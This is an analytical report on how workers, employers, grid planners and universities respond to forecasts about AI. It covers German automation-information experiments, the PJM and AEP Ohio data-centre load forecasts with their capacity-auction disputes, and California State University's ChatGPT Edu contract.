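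The people who ignored the 2026 forecast do not seem to have lost much. Blake (2026) notes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that AI had still not caused widespread unemployment by late October 2026. An official who wants the public to prepare therefore can't assume that ignoring a warning is a mistake.

### What German tax advisers did with an official estimate

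Employers decide whom to hire and which software to buy, so their reaction matters more directly for jobs. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested how German tax advisers reacted to figures from the Job-Futuromat, a tool built by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. For each occupation, the tool estimates the share of core tasks that a computer or a computer-controlled machine could already do without human help. It doesn't predict when firms will automate those tasks or how many will.

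Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers emailed more than 80,000 addresses from the official register. The final sample had 1,736 respondents, most of them self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees. Each respondent guessed how far four occupations could be automated. The researchers then showed each respondent, at random, the official figures for the two lower-skilled occupations, the two higher-skilled ones, all four, or none.

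| Occupation | Official estimate | Respondents who guessed lower | Average rise in belief after seeing all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Brüll and colleagues estimated that a change in beliefs of this size raised the share of firms planning to train their staff by 5 percentage points, from 76%, and the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 points, from 71%. Respondents also raised their forecast of profit growth by 2.6 points but their forecast of wage growth by only 0.3 points, so they expected to keep most of the gains. Their plans for hiring and dismissals over the next three years did not detectably change.

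Respondents may not act on the plans they state in a survey, so the researchers also looked at behaviour. They offered a link about AI tools for tax work to respondents who had not heard of such tools. The changed beliefs raised the share of this group who clicked by 2.4 percentage points, from 81%. The researchers also matched the firms to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements for April to August 2025. The estimated effect on the chance of advertising a job was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to +0.50.

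Brüll and colleagues say this interval excludes even moderate effects. That is true in percentage points, but only 1.3% of firms advertised at all, or roughly 23 firms if that rate held across the whole sample. Relative to that 1.3%, the interval runs from a fall of about 15% to a rise of about 38%. The result is good evidence that the estimates did not cause a hiring freeze in the first few months, but weak evidence about smaller changes or about what the firms will do after a few years of using the software.

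Employers had reasons to go on hiring clerks even after reading that software can do 100% of a clerk's core tasks. Clerks were scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023. German law requires a licensed adviser for some filings and fixes the price of many services, so a firm that works faster mostly gains by taking on more clients. Several respondents wrote that tax advice is a "people's business". Some clients still hand over a box of receipts at the end of the year and want to talk to someone about it. As in radiology, the estimate was about tasks, and the number of staff also depended on other things.

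### What workers said they would do

In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed 3,012 employed Germans in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They used figures from the same tool to tell a random group how much of their own occupation machines could already do. About two-thirds of all respondents had underestimated this share.

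The researchers asked people how likely they were, within two years, to take a course of at least 120 hours for their current job or to retrain for a different one. The information raised the average likelihood of further training by 2.3 percentage points from 41%, and of retraining by 3.4 points from 27%. Nearly all of the increase came from people in occupations where machines could do at least half of the core tasks. Their answers rose by 4.6 and 5.2 points, and they also became willing to give up slightly more of their pay while they trained.

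However, the treated workers did not ask for information about courses and funding more often than the control group, and the occupations they would retrain for did not have lower automation scores. They had learned that their own job was exposed, but not which jobs were safer. Better advice might help, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares six projections of which occupations AI will affect and finds that they disagree markedly. The jobs a worker considered safe would therefore depend on which projection the adviser used.

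For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) surveyed 4,284 workers in the United States in March and April 2022 and asked how likely each was to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Half of the respondents then saw a figure for their own occupation. Some were told it came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs, but in both cases it was the average guess of workers in an earlier survey. The stated source made only a small difference.

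People who saw a figure higher than their own guess wanted more redistribution and more public money for adult retraining. A figure at least 50 points above their guess raised the average income tax rate they favoured by 4 points and roughly doubled the basic income they wanted. They also became more inclined to join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

The Americans who received bad news about their own jobs wanted the government to do more but did not plan to do more themselves, while the Germans planned more training but kept the same policy views. Some of this difference arose because the studies asked different questions. Lergetporer and colleagues asked mainly about training policy, which most Germans already supported, while Golin and Rauh asked for preferred tax rates and sums of money. The form of the information probably mattered too, because a high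 chance of losing your job gives you a reason to want insurance, while a list of tasks that machines can do gives you a reason to learn other tasks.

Menon and Zhang's respondents read about the whole labour market, which may be why their policy views did not change. Golin and Rauh cite an earlier experiment in which information about the economy as a whole changed people's views of the economy, but not their views of their own occupation or of policy.

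### What one message can show

In all four experiments, people answered questions soon after reading a short text or looking at a chart. Random assignment makes the results trustworthy measures of how the text or chart affected beliefs and stated intentions. Apart from clicks and requests for information, only Brüll and colleagues tracked what people later did, and only for a few months.

The control groups had already seen forecasts in the same newspapers as everyone else, so these experiments measured only the effect of one more message. They could not detect the effect of earlier messages, however large, because both groups would share it. They would miss the effects of institutions' actions for the same reason. If a professional body cut its courses for tax clerks because it believed the official estimate of 100%, every firm in Brüll and colleagues' sample would find fewer clerks to hire,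 whichever chart it had seen.

Beliefs do seem to have changed a good deal outside the experiments. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The 35% over ten years in Golin and Rauh's 2022 survey would be about 8% over two years if the risk were spread evenly. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and people often give similar percentages whatever period you ask about. It still suggests that workers are much more afraid than in 2022, which could be because of forecasts, news of layoffs or their own use of the tools.

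Greater fear of AI has not yet produced strong political conflict over it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, measuring both survey answers and signatures on real online petitions. Participants knew little about AI and automation, but pessimism about the effect on jobs was widespread, and many already wanted the government to act. Another warning has less room to change the views of people who are already this pessimistic.

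Menon and Zhang suggest surveying the same people several times. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes closer to that with a field experiment that asked participants every week about a basic income, among other things. The persuasion had little effect, but it was done covertly by an AI system. A forecast that employers, teachers and politicians all repeat may work differently, because each person can see the others acting on it.

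### Support that does not depend on a warning

The German results suggest that warning workers is worth the small expense. If stated likelihoods were accurate, telling 1,000 workers in highly automatable jobs about their occupation's risk of automation would lead about 46 more of them to take a long course, but about 580 would still not take one. When Lergetporer and colleagues asked what kept people from training, 45% said money, 45% said a lack of support from their employer and 35% said time, none of which a more alarming forecast would address.

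Subsidies do not fully solve the problem either. Since 2020, a German law has let the Federal Employment Agency pay up to the full cost of courses longer than 120 hours, depending on firm size. The law is meant especially for people whose jobs could be replaced by technology. Two years later, money was still the most common obstacle to training, and 40% of respondents did not want to take part in anything the agency offered. Many Germans associate the agency with unemployment. Paid training during working hours, arranged through the employer, would avoid many of these problems, and workers could benefit without believing a forecast.

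Income support is easier to start automatically. On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act as a safeguard against job losses from AI. Blake reports that under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers and set national minimum standards for benefits, which vary widely between states. If the bill passed, the longer benefits could start without anyone having predicted the layoffs correctly or Congress agreeing on their cause.

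It would be hard to establish whether AI had caused job losses. Steele and Cruz describe recent research that attributes the fall in entry-level hiring mainly to remote work, which makes junior staff harder to train. In the same data, the jobs that people can do remotely overlap heavily with those that generative AI can do, with a correlation of 0.7. If a trigger required proof that AI had caused the losses, people could therefore argue for years about whether it had been met. A trigger based on the unemployment rate would use a figure that the government already publishes.

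AI could do a lot of damage without raising unemployment to the 8.5% threshold. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths to 2030, and in the modest one AI raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the rate started at 4.5%, it would have to rise by four points, 40 times as much, to trigger the longer benefits. Job losses could also be severe but concentrated. If AI put a third of workers out of a job in occupations that employ 6% of the labour force, the national rate would rise by only two points, to 6.5%, and those workers would get no extra weeks of benefits. A second trigger based on unemployment within an occupation or a region would catch such cases, but it would go off by mistake more often because statistics for small groups are noisier.

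Some organisations would rather not wait for a threshold. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for strengthening the safety net now for people who lose a job for any reason, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delay. Permanent support costs money in good years, but because it is triggered by the worker's own dismissal, it also reaches a clerk who loses a job while national unemployment is low.

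Retraining is harder to start this way because of its lead time. A government would have to pay for some spare training capacity before the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, and the amount would still depend on a forecast. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on work in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. Much of that work also needs training, so it would have the same lead-time problem.

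## Power grids planned around data-centre forecasts

Grid planners face the same lead-time problem as retraining agencies, with far more money at stake. A transmission line can take longer to build than the data centre that needs it, so planners have to start work based on a forecast. They need to predict how much people will use AI, because demand for power depends on it, and where data centres will be built, because a developer can often choose another state. Most of the forecasts come from utilities, many of which earn more when forecast demand is high.

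PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, runs the high-voltage network and wholesale power markets for 13 states and Washington, D.C., a region of about 67 million people. Its planners measure demand in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). For comparison, New York City needs about 10 GW at its peak.

### From a connection request to a household bill

A developer starts by asking the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Where requests are free, the developer can approach several utilities and build wherever power is available soonest. If a developer asks five utilities for 500 MW each, the requests add up to 2,500 MW, but only 500 MW of demand will appear.

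The utility then decides which requests to include in its forecast. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts Drive Electric Prices Higher*, the utility sends PJM a standard forecast and a separate list of additions for big customers that the standard forecast would miss. Under PJM's guidelines, the utility should have a signed agreement with each of these customers. The requirements are much looser for growth across a whole industry, and data-centre growth could qualify. PJM can revise the figures before adding them to its regional forecast. The association says PJM usually changes little, though Utility Dive reports that PJM tightened its checks in 2025.

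The regional forecast determines how much PJM tries to buy in its capacity auction, which pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. All sellers in an area receive the same price, so a small increase in demand can raise the cost a lot. If 2% more demand pushed the price up by 30%, the total cost would rise by about 33% (1.02 × 1.30 = 1.326), and nearly all of the increase would go to plants that were going to sell their capacity anyway.

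PJM also uses the forecast to plan new lines. It simulates the network at the predicted peak demand, including when part of it has already failed, and looks for places where the equipment could not handle the load. Utilities build the upgrades, and customers pay for them over many years.

PJM bills each electricity supplier for capacity according to its customers' share of demand in the five highest summer hours, as Liu (2026) explains in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*. The price in the next auction must fall between $181.91 and $337.83 per megawatt per day. A household that draws 3 kilowatts in those hours would owe about $199 a year at the lower limit and $370 at the upper one. A data centre that exists only in the forecast raises the price for everyone else but pays nothing, because it draws no power in those hours.

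PJM's independent market monitor estimates that, over three auctions, data centres not yet built added $21.3 billion to capacity costs, while those already running added $1.8 billion. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports another $6.3 billion for the auction held in summer 2026. The total of $29.4 billion is nearly half of what the four auctions cost. PJM buys capacity ahead of time, and many of the unbuilt data centres may be running when the capacity is due. The $21.3 billion is therefore not simply the cost of bad forecasts, though it will have bought little if those data centres are not running by then.

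Capacity costs for the year from June 2025 rose sevenfold to $14.4 billion, enough to add 10% to 20% to bills at some utilities, according to EUCI's *Consumer Advocates from Multiple States Seek FERC Relief from Crushing Capacity Rates*. Capacity is only part of the cost of power, however. Data centres accounted for 9% of PJM's total wholesale costs in the year to August, according to the monitor, a much smaller share than in the capacity auctions (Howland, 2026).

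In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM instead. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the rebuilt model. Both they and the monitor can be right, because the monitor estimates what the auctions would have cost without data centres under PJM's rules, while they estimate what the auctions would have cost with better rules. The two estimates would include some of the same costs.

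### Who gains from a high forecast

Transmission utilities earn money on what they build, whether or not much electricity flows through it. When the forecast is higher, PJM's simulations show more weak points in the grid, so utilities build more and profit more. Owners of existing power plants gain from a higher auction price, and developers gain a place in the queue. PJM doesn't profit this way, but people would probably blame it more for a blackout than for buying too much capacity.

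If the forecast demand never arrives, someone still has to pay for the equipment built to meet it. Utilities call this a stranded cost. In a competitive industry the shareholders would bear it, but a monopoly utility can usually recover it through its customers' rates. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains that utilities therefore have every reason to forecast high demand. Its members buy a lot of electricity, so they have their own interest in low forecasts.

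The manufacturers point out that PJM's forecasts from before 2022 were well above the demand that followed. That is a reason for suspicion, but those forecasts came from a period of slow growth, and the same method could still underestimate demand during an AI boom.

### AEP Ohio's data-centre tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, is part of American Electric Power (AEP), which operates in several states. By 2024, AEP Ohio had so many requests for power from data centres in central Ohio that it had stopped accepting new ones. Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?* that 50 customers had asked for a total of 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand.

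That year, AEP told PJM that it could not sign contracts with these customers because it lacked the transmission capacity to serve them, and could not add the capacity because it had no signed contracts. To get around this, it included some unsigned demand in its forecast.

In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a tariff, or set of prices and terms, for data centres. A developer has to pay a non-refundable fee for an engineering study to stay in the queue for a grid connection. If it goes ahead, it posts collateral and signs a contract of up to 12 years, with an exit fee for leaving early. Each month it pays for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. The utility, AEP Ohio, had asked for a 90% minimum.

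A customer that reserves 100 MW but uses only 40 MW pays for either the capacity it used or the minimum share of its reservation that it must pay for, whichever is larger. It does not pay for the rest of the reserved capacity.

| Minimum payment | Customer pays for | Unpaid capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 MW | 60 MW |
| 60% | 60 MW | 40 MW |
| 85% | 85 MW | 15 MW |

Ohio already had a 60% minimum, so the tariff reduces unpaid capacity from 40 MW to 15 MW. With no minimum, 60 MW would be unpaid. The minimum covers only certain parts of the bill.

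Other customers could still have to pay for the line after the contract ends. If a utility recovers the cost in equal payments over 40 years, a customer who pays 85% of each payment for 12 years and then leaves has covered about a quarter of it. The real share would be higher, because utilities usually recover more of the cost in the early years. Another customer might take over the capacity, but if the line was built mainly for data centres, several may leave at once.

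### What happened to the 30 gigawatts

Only 13 GW of projects remained once developers had to pay for a study. By February 2026, they had signed new contracts for 5.6 GW, bringing AEP Ohio's total under contract to roughly 18 GW. Zach Miller, who manages data-centre connections at AEP Ohio, told Tomich that the tariff was working as intended and that the rules were separating real projects from "tire kickers".

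Supporters of the tariff often cite the fall from 30 GW to 5.6 GW. The manufacturers reply that the 30 GW was never a planning forecast and may have consisted largely of inquiries from companies comparing locations. Staff at the state commission also found double counting. AEP's documents mostly support the manufacturers on this point. In 2024, AEP told PJM that requests came to about 35 GW, then reduced the number before including it in the forecast. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) shows what it did a year later, after the tariff was introduced.

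| AEP Ohio's unsigned demand | 2024 forecast | 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | About 35 GW | 38 GW |
| Test for inclusion | Controls land and is ready to sign | Has paid for a study |
| Demand that passed | About 11 GW | 13.0 GW |
| Share counted | 60% | 85% |
| Sent to PJM | 6.7 GW | 11.1 GW |

AEP Ohio's tariff was meant to protect households from data-centre costs, but it raised the forecast that helps to set those costs. The utility sent PJM more unsigned demand after the tariff than before it. Slightly more demand qualified under the tariff's fee than under the old test of land and readiness. AEP also multiplied the result by the tariff's new 85% minimum, instead of the 60% it had used before. According to the manufacturers, that change alone added at least 3.3 GW.

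The 85% figure is a plausible guess at how much a finished data centre will use, since AEP says that its data centres run on average at more than 80% of their peak, and the largest ones at up to 95%. But AEP made no allowance for developers who pay for a study and then withdraw when they learn what the connection will cost or how long it will take. Developers went on to sign for 5.6 GW, which was 43% of what they had paid to study and about half of what AEP had put in the forecast. The old 60% figure would have given 7.8 GW, which is closer, but mostly by luck, because 60%, like 85%, was a billing rule.

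The manufacturers blame these forecasts for new lines and higher capacity prices. Their complaint about the lines is stronger, because AEP's 2025 forecast has the unsigned demand starting in 2031, and the next capacity auction covers the year to May 2030. The projects due by 2030 have signed contracts. Of these projects, 77% have contracts that require the customer to pay whether or not it takes the power, and the rest have agreements that cover only the cost of connecting them.

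AEP Ohio told Utility Dive that it was changing its forecasts to include only demand under signed contracts, a change that answers the manufacturers' best objection. AEP had forecast that large customers would eventually add 22.3 GW in its Ohio territory, so a total of roughly 18 GW would cut the whole forecast by about a fifth, which is modest compared with the headline figure.

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, objects that the tariff also deters good customers. The figures so far don't show whether this is true, because a request withdrawn when a fee appears may have come from a speculator or from a company that would have built in Ohio but found better terms in Indiana. It would help to know how many of the companies that left the queue have since built elsewhere. Some developers are avoiding the grid, with more than 1.8 GW of gas plants planned to supply Ohio data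 centres directly. AEP Ohio replies that the terms protect existing customers, who would otherwise pay for equipment that a data centre requested but did not use.

### PJM's emergency purchase

The PJM region as a whole had a more urgent problem, a shortage of capacity. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that the auction held in summer 2026 reached the highest price allowed but still left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability target for the year starting in June 2028. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the result showed that the system does not bring new capacity online.

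PJM responded with a plan to buy the missing capacity separately, in a one-time "reliability backstop" that would use contracts of up to 15 years. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM expects data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, and that PJM says the plan depends on states protecting their own households from the cost. Maryland's consumer advocate challenged the plan, estimating that it could cost customers $562 million (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

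PJM planned to take offers from 30 September to 21 October. The day before bidding was to open, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, suspended the purchase for five months to settle how to divide the cost. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, calls the decision a partial approval, while PJM says FERC largely accepted the plan.

During the delay, utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. As a result, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, a cut of more than 90% from 6,800 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If PJM had kept to its original dates, it could have been choosing 15-year contracts for the full 6,800 MW while utilities were lowering the forecasts that justified them.

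Under its amended plan, PJM is willing to pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt per day (PJM 2026). At that price, 6,800 MW would cost $1.38 billion a year, or about $20.7 billion over 15 years, and 630 MW would cost $128 million a year, or $1.9 billion over the same period. These are upper limits, and customers would get some value from the extra plants, particularly if demand arrived later. A dispute about how to divide the bill, rather than any doubt at FERC about the forecast, held up the purchase, so customers were lucky that the dispute lasted as long as it did.

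The lower forecasts may have several causes. In 2026 PJM began asking utilities for proof of firm commitments for the near-term years, and required them to ask customers whether they had requested the same connection elsewhere. It also hired an outside consultant to study data-centre demand, including how fast people will adopt AI (PJM, 2026). But some projects had become less likely regardless of these changes. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) mentions growing local opposition to data centres. It also notes that Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, had cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW by July, before the new submissions were due. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate that the midterm elections put 191 GW of planned data centres at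 new risk nationwide, much of it in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

The price in PJM's summer auction might have reached the limit even with a lower forecast, because there would still have been a shortfall of 630 MW. A lower forecast therefore does not mean that PJM overpaid by a similar proportion. The difference matters much more for the long contracts, because buying ten times too much cannot be corrected at the next auction.

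### The dispute over the December auction

PJM plans to open its next capacity auction on 9 December 2026, for the year starting in June 2029. It will use a forecast it prepared in 2025, although it expects to publish a new one in January. In August, the Maryland advocate asked PJM to adjust the auction target if the utilities' new figures showed that the 2025 forecast was too high.

As another way to deal with the problem, PJM had proposed that data centres without matching new power plants connect only if PJM could cut their supply when power ran short. It also planned to leave new data-centre demand out of the December auction. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC rejected most of this in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared to discriminate between customers. PJM then put the data centres back into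 the auction.

Consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November to delay its base capacity auction, Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. When PJM's board refused, the advocates for Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took the matter to FERC. They want a separate auction for data centres, so that the companies building them pay for their own capacity. The monitor estimates that going ahead with the current forecast will add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs.

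Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reports PJM's reply. Its lawyers say that uncertainty about data centres is no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts. The board's chair, Paula Conboy, says the auction date has been fixed since 2024, that a late change would disrupt the market, and that removing data centres could leave the region with too little power. She also points to the price cap. The advocates answer that the cap limits the price per megawatt but not how many megawatts PJM buys, and that PJM would still have two and a half years before it needed the capacity.

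The lawyers' argument about uncertainty is weak. Ordinary forecasting errors come from millions of customers and partly cancel out, but Exelon's figures show that a few companies can withdraw several gigawatts within about seven months. PJM already treats large customers as a special case when it vets forecasts. The argument about disruption is stronger. Investors decide whether to build power plants partly on whether they trust the auction timetable, and PJM has already postponed one purchase this year.

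FERC had not ruled by 4 December. Liu reports that the commission gave other parties until 17 December to respond, two days after bidding was due to close. The advocates warn that FERC may be unable to rerun the auction or order refunds afterwards, so a ruling in their favour may come too late to provide a remedy.

### Charging for a place in the forecast

AEP Ohio and PJM both got lower forecasts after they asked for firmer commitments. It is reasonable to think the new forecasts are more accurate, since a developer who has posted collateral is more likely to build than one who has only made an inquiry. But nobody can check yet, because most of the data centres are due between 2028 and 2035. After years of inflated requests, people can easily mistake a lower forecast for a more accurate one.

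A payment also reflects how much risk a company will accept, and AI companies may accept a lot. Suppose that being one megawatt short would cost a company ten times as much as paying for an idle one. It makes sense for that company to keep reserving capacity until the chance of needing another megawatt drops to one in eleven, or 9%. Its reservation would then be near the top of its forecast range, and the total of many such reservations would still be too high. A minimum payment would protect other customers from much of the cost, but the planner would still have to adjust the total downward.

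Collateral works well if one developer fails, but it protects a utility's other customers least if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because many developers will then fail together and no new customer will want the capacity they leave behind. A utility can prepare for this by asking for more collateral where data centres make up most of the new demand, and by building in stages as customers sign contracts.

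Penalties for high forecasts can lead utilities to forecast too little growth. PJM's amended plan divides the cost of the emergency purchase according to each area's expected growth in large customers, so a utility that reports more growth increases its own area's share. The utilities are due to report again before bidding opens in March, and they will have a reason to leave out projects that are likely but not certain. If those data centres open, the whole region will be short of power. Pennsylvania has passed a law requiring its own regulator to check utilities' forecasts, and an Ohio senator has proposed a second forecast from an independent party. An outside forecast is a useful check because the forecaster has no stake in whether it is high or low.

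Underbuilding can be very expensive too. At $555 a day, one spare megawatt costs about $203,000 a year. If a blackout costs customers $10,000 for each megawatt-hour they go without, a plausible round figure, the spare megawatt must prevent about 20 hours of blackout a year to pay for itself. That is a lot for a modern grid, so buying 6,000 MW too many would cost more than it saved in most years. But an average price is a poor measure of the harm from a long blackout in a heatwave, when people die, and planners are right to keep a margin for that.

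Grid capacity can also attract the demand it was built for. Developers compare locations by how soon and how cheaply they can connect, so a region that builds lines for 10 GW of data centres is more likely to get them, which would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling. A low forecast may also come true if the region refuses to build and developers go elsewhere. An accurate forecast therefore would not show that the region had made a good choice, and Ohio's legislators still have to decide how many data centres they want and on what terms.

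Planners could depend less on forecasts by connecting data centres on the condition that they reduce their use when the grid is short of power. If a forecast was wrong, the data centre would lose some hours of computing, but households would not have to pay for a power plant. The plan that FERC rejected was based on this idea. FERC objected partly because the plan intruded on the states' powers, so state regulators may be better placed to try it.

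## Universities and conferences that expect AI use whatever they decide

University leaders often argue that students and staff will use AI anyway, so the university has to build around it. The premise is a forecast of adoption, and by late 2026 it is a safe one. Unlike the broader claim that nobody can stop AI development, it is about people the university teaches, grades and employs, so the university has some influence over whether it comes true. A university that gives everyone a chatbot account may increase the AI use it was preparing for, just as a region that builds power lines for data centres may attract them.

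An institution that correctly forecasts AI use must still decide whether to supply the tool, what to assess, and who is responsible for any harm. Expecting every student to use a chatbot is a good reason for an administrator to change the take-home essay, but not enough reason to buy the chatbot.

### California State University's contract

California State University (CSU) is a public system of 22 campuses with about 470,000 students and 63,000 employees. In January 2025 it signed an 18-month contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. The contract cost $16.9 million, according to *AB 2392* (2026), the California Assembly's analysis of a bill responding to the purchase. LAist's *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all* uses public records to break this down into about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and $15 million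 for 500,000 users in the following year. In May 2026, CSU renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year, according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026).

Officials justified the purchase partly by forecasting that graduates would need AI at work. Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told state legislators that "we can't just sit back and let it go by", according to CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI noted in its announcement that ChatGPT already had more than 300 million weekly users. Yet CSU called its own adoption of AI "unprecedented" in a press release, which Sonoma State University published as *CSU announces landmark public-private initiative*. By that description, CSU was doing more than keeping up with its students. An internal planning document from December 2024, which NPR obtained, described a partnership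 with OpenAI as a "huge branding" opportunity, and a university gets most of that benefit by moving first.

Clark's other argument, which relied less on prediction, was that a system-wide contract would give everyone the same access. Richer campuses were already negotiating their own deals, and some students and employees were paying for subscriptions that others could not afford.

The chancellor's office chose OpenAI without competitive bidding. It says it evaluated several companies, found OpenAI to be the cheapest, and acted on the recommendations of a committee on generative AI. In its *Request for Additional Faculty Membership* (2024), the system's Academic Senate complained that only two of the committee's members were faculty, and LAist later counted three out of about two dozen. The Cal State Student Association also had an appointee on the committee, but its vice president for systemwide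 affairs, Katie Karroum, learned of the contract from a press release.

CSU was short of money throughout. It faced $144 million in budget cuts when it renewed the contract, according to EdSource's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*, and the new contract's annual cost equals about 9% of those cuts. CSU says the money for the first contract came from one-time funds in the chancellor's office, not campus budgets.

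### What CSU found out afterwards

In autumn 2025, researchers at San Diego State University surveyed all of California State University, the system it belongs to. The system's report, *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), covers answers from 94,060 people, including 80,626 students, or about 17% of the student body. Of the students who replied, 53% used AI regularly and 64% said it had helped their learning, but 65% were sceptical about AI in education. Among faculty, 56% reported a positive effect on their teaching and research and 52% a negative one, so at least 8% reported both.

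These are opinions about learning. The researchers did not test what anyone had learned or ask whether CSU should have bought ChatGPT Edu. CSU had hired a firm to assess its return on the contract, with learning outcomes among the criteria. But when Clark defended the renewal to NPR, he cited the AI committee's unanimous recommendation and the positive answers in the survey.

By April 2026, only 16% of faculty and 0.7% of students (about 3,300) had completed CSU's voluntary course, which was supposed to make the tool useful. By then, roughly 3,300 people had signed a petition to cancel the contract.

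The renewal price was low, at about $24 a year for each person entitled to an account. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* gives a price of $144 for faculty and staff there. But many CSU accounts are idle. About 84% of students in the survey used ChatGPT, and only a quarter of those students used the CSU version. If the respondents were typical, and about 60% of employees use their accounts, CSU has roughly 137,000 active users and pays $95 a year for each. People who use AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would make the true cost per user higher.

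### Whether the purchase raised AI use

By the same figures, CSU's purchase can have directly led at most 21% of students to use ChatGPT, since 84% used it and a quarter of those did so through CSU. Many of that 21% would probably have used the free version otherwise. The purchase may have mattered more for employees, since more than half of faculty and about two-thirds of staff accessed AI tools through their institution. It could also have had indirect effects, because professors can more easily build assignments around a chatbot when every student has an account.

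The forecast that students would use AI anyway was therefore right, but that weakens the case for buying the licence. Students were using ChatGPT without CSU's licence, so it has to be worth its price for other reasons, such as higher usage limits, equal access and privacy. The privacy benefit depends on students trusting CSU, and the Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026) reports that some preferred the free version because they feared CSU could monitor them on the licensed one. Others did not know they had an account.

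CSU could have measured its own influence. In the first half of 2025 it paid for only 40,000 users. If it had chosen those users, or a few campuses, at random, it could have compared their AI use and exam results with everyone else's before paying for 500,000.

It also gave up some flexibility. Clark told LAist that the first contract was short because something better might emerge. The renewal is twice as long and covers more users. According to SJSU, the San José campus, recent graduates can keep their accounts for a year under the new licence.

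### The case for refusing

Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney, two professors at San Francisco State University, do not want CSU to supply the chatbot at all. In their petition, *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, they object that it is a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed or trained for education and does not answer from reliable peer-reviewed sources. In an essay for the American Association of University Professors, they argue that the deal could lower the value of a CSU degree, make writing and grading meaningless, and expose students to psychological harm. In *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism*, Lincoln and Kenney (2026) add that the renewal works against the university's mission and costs over $1 million a month.

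Other opponents have different reasons. *CSU AI Contractor OpenAI Partners with Trump's Department of War*, an appeal by the California Faculty Association (the faculty union), concerns OpenAI's military contract. A computer science student told NPR that she had meant to use AI to learn the basics of coding but ended up avoiding the effort of learning them.

Some of the petition's claims are too strong. It describes ChatGPT Edu as identical to the free version apart from privacy and security, but LAist reports that the paid version also allows more messages. Two professors at Chico State, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, reply that without the contract, students who cannot pay would have a worse tool and the university's data would be less secure. That is a reasonable argument for some kind of licence, but it does not show that all 500,000 people need accounts. CSU could have offered them only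 to those who asked.

A university can refuse to buy the tool and still expect students to use it. Lincoln told the Los Angeles Times (*A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses*, 2026) that she had redesigned many of her assignments, using in-class exams and creative presentations, so that students could not easily complete them with AI. She plans her own courses around the adoption forecast but rejects the purchase that officials based on it. Kenney's request is also modest. She told NPR that refusal "needs to be a position that's on the table".

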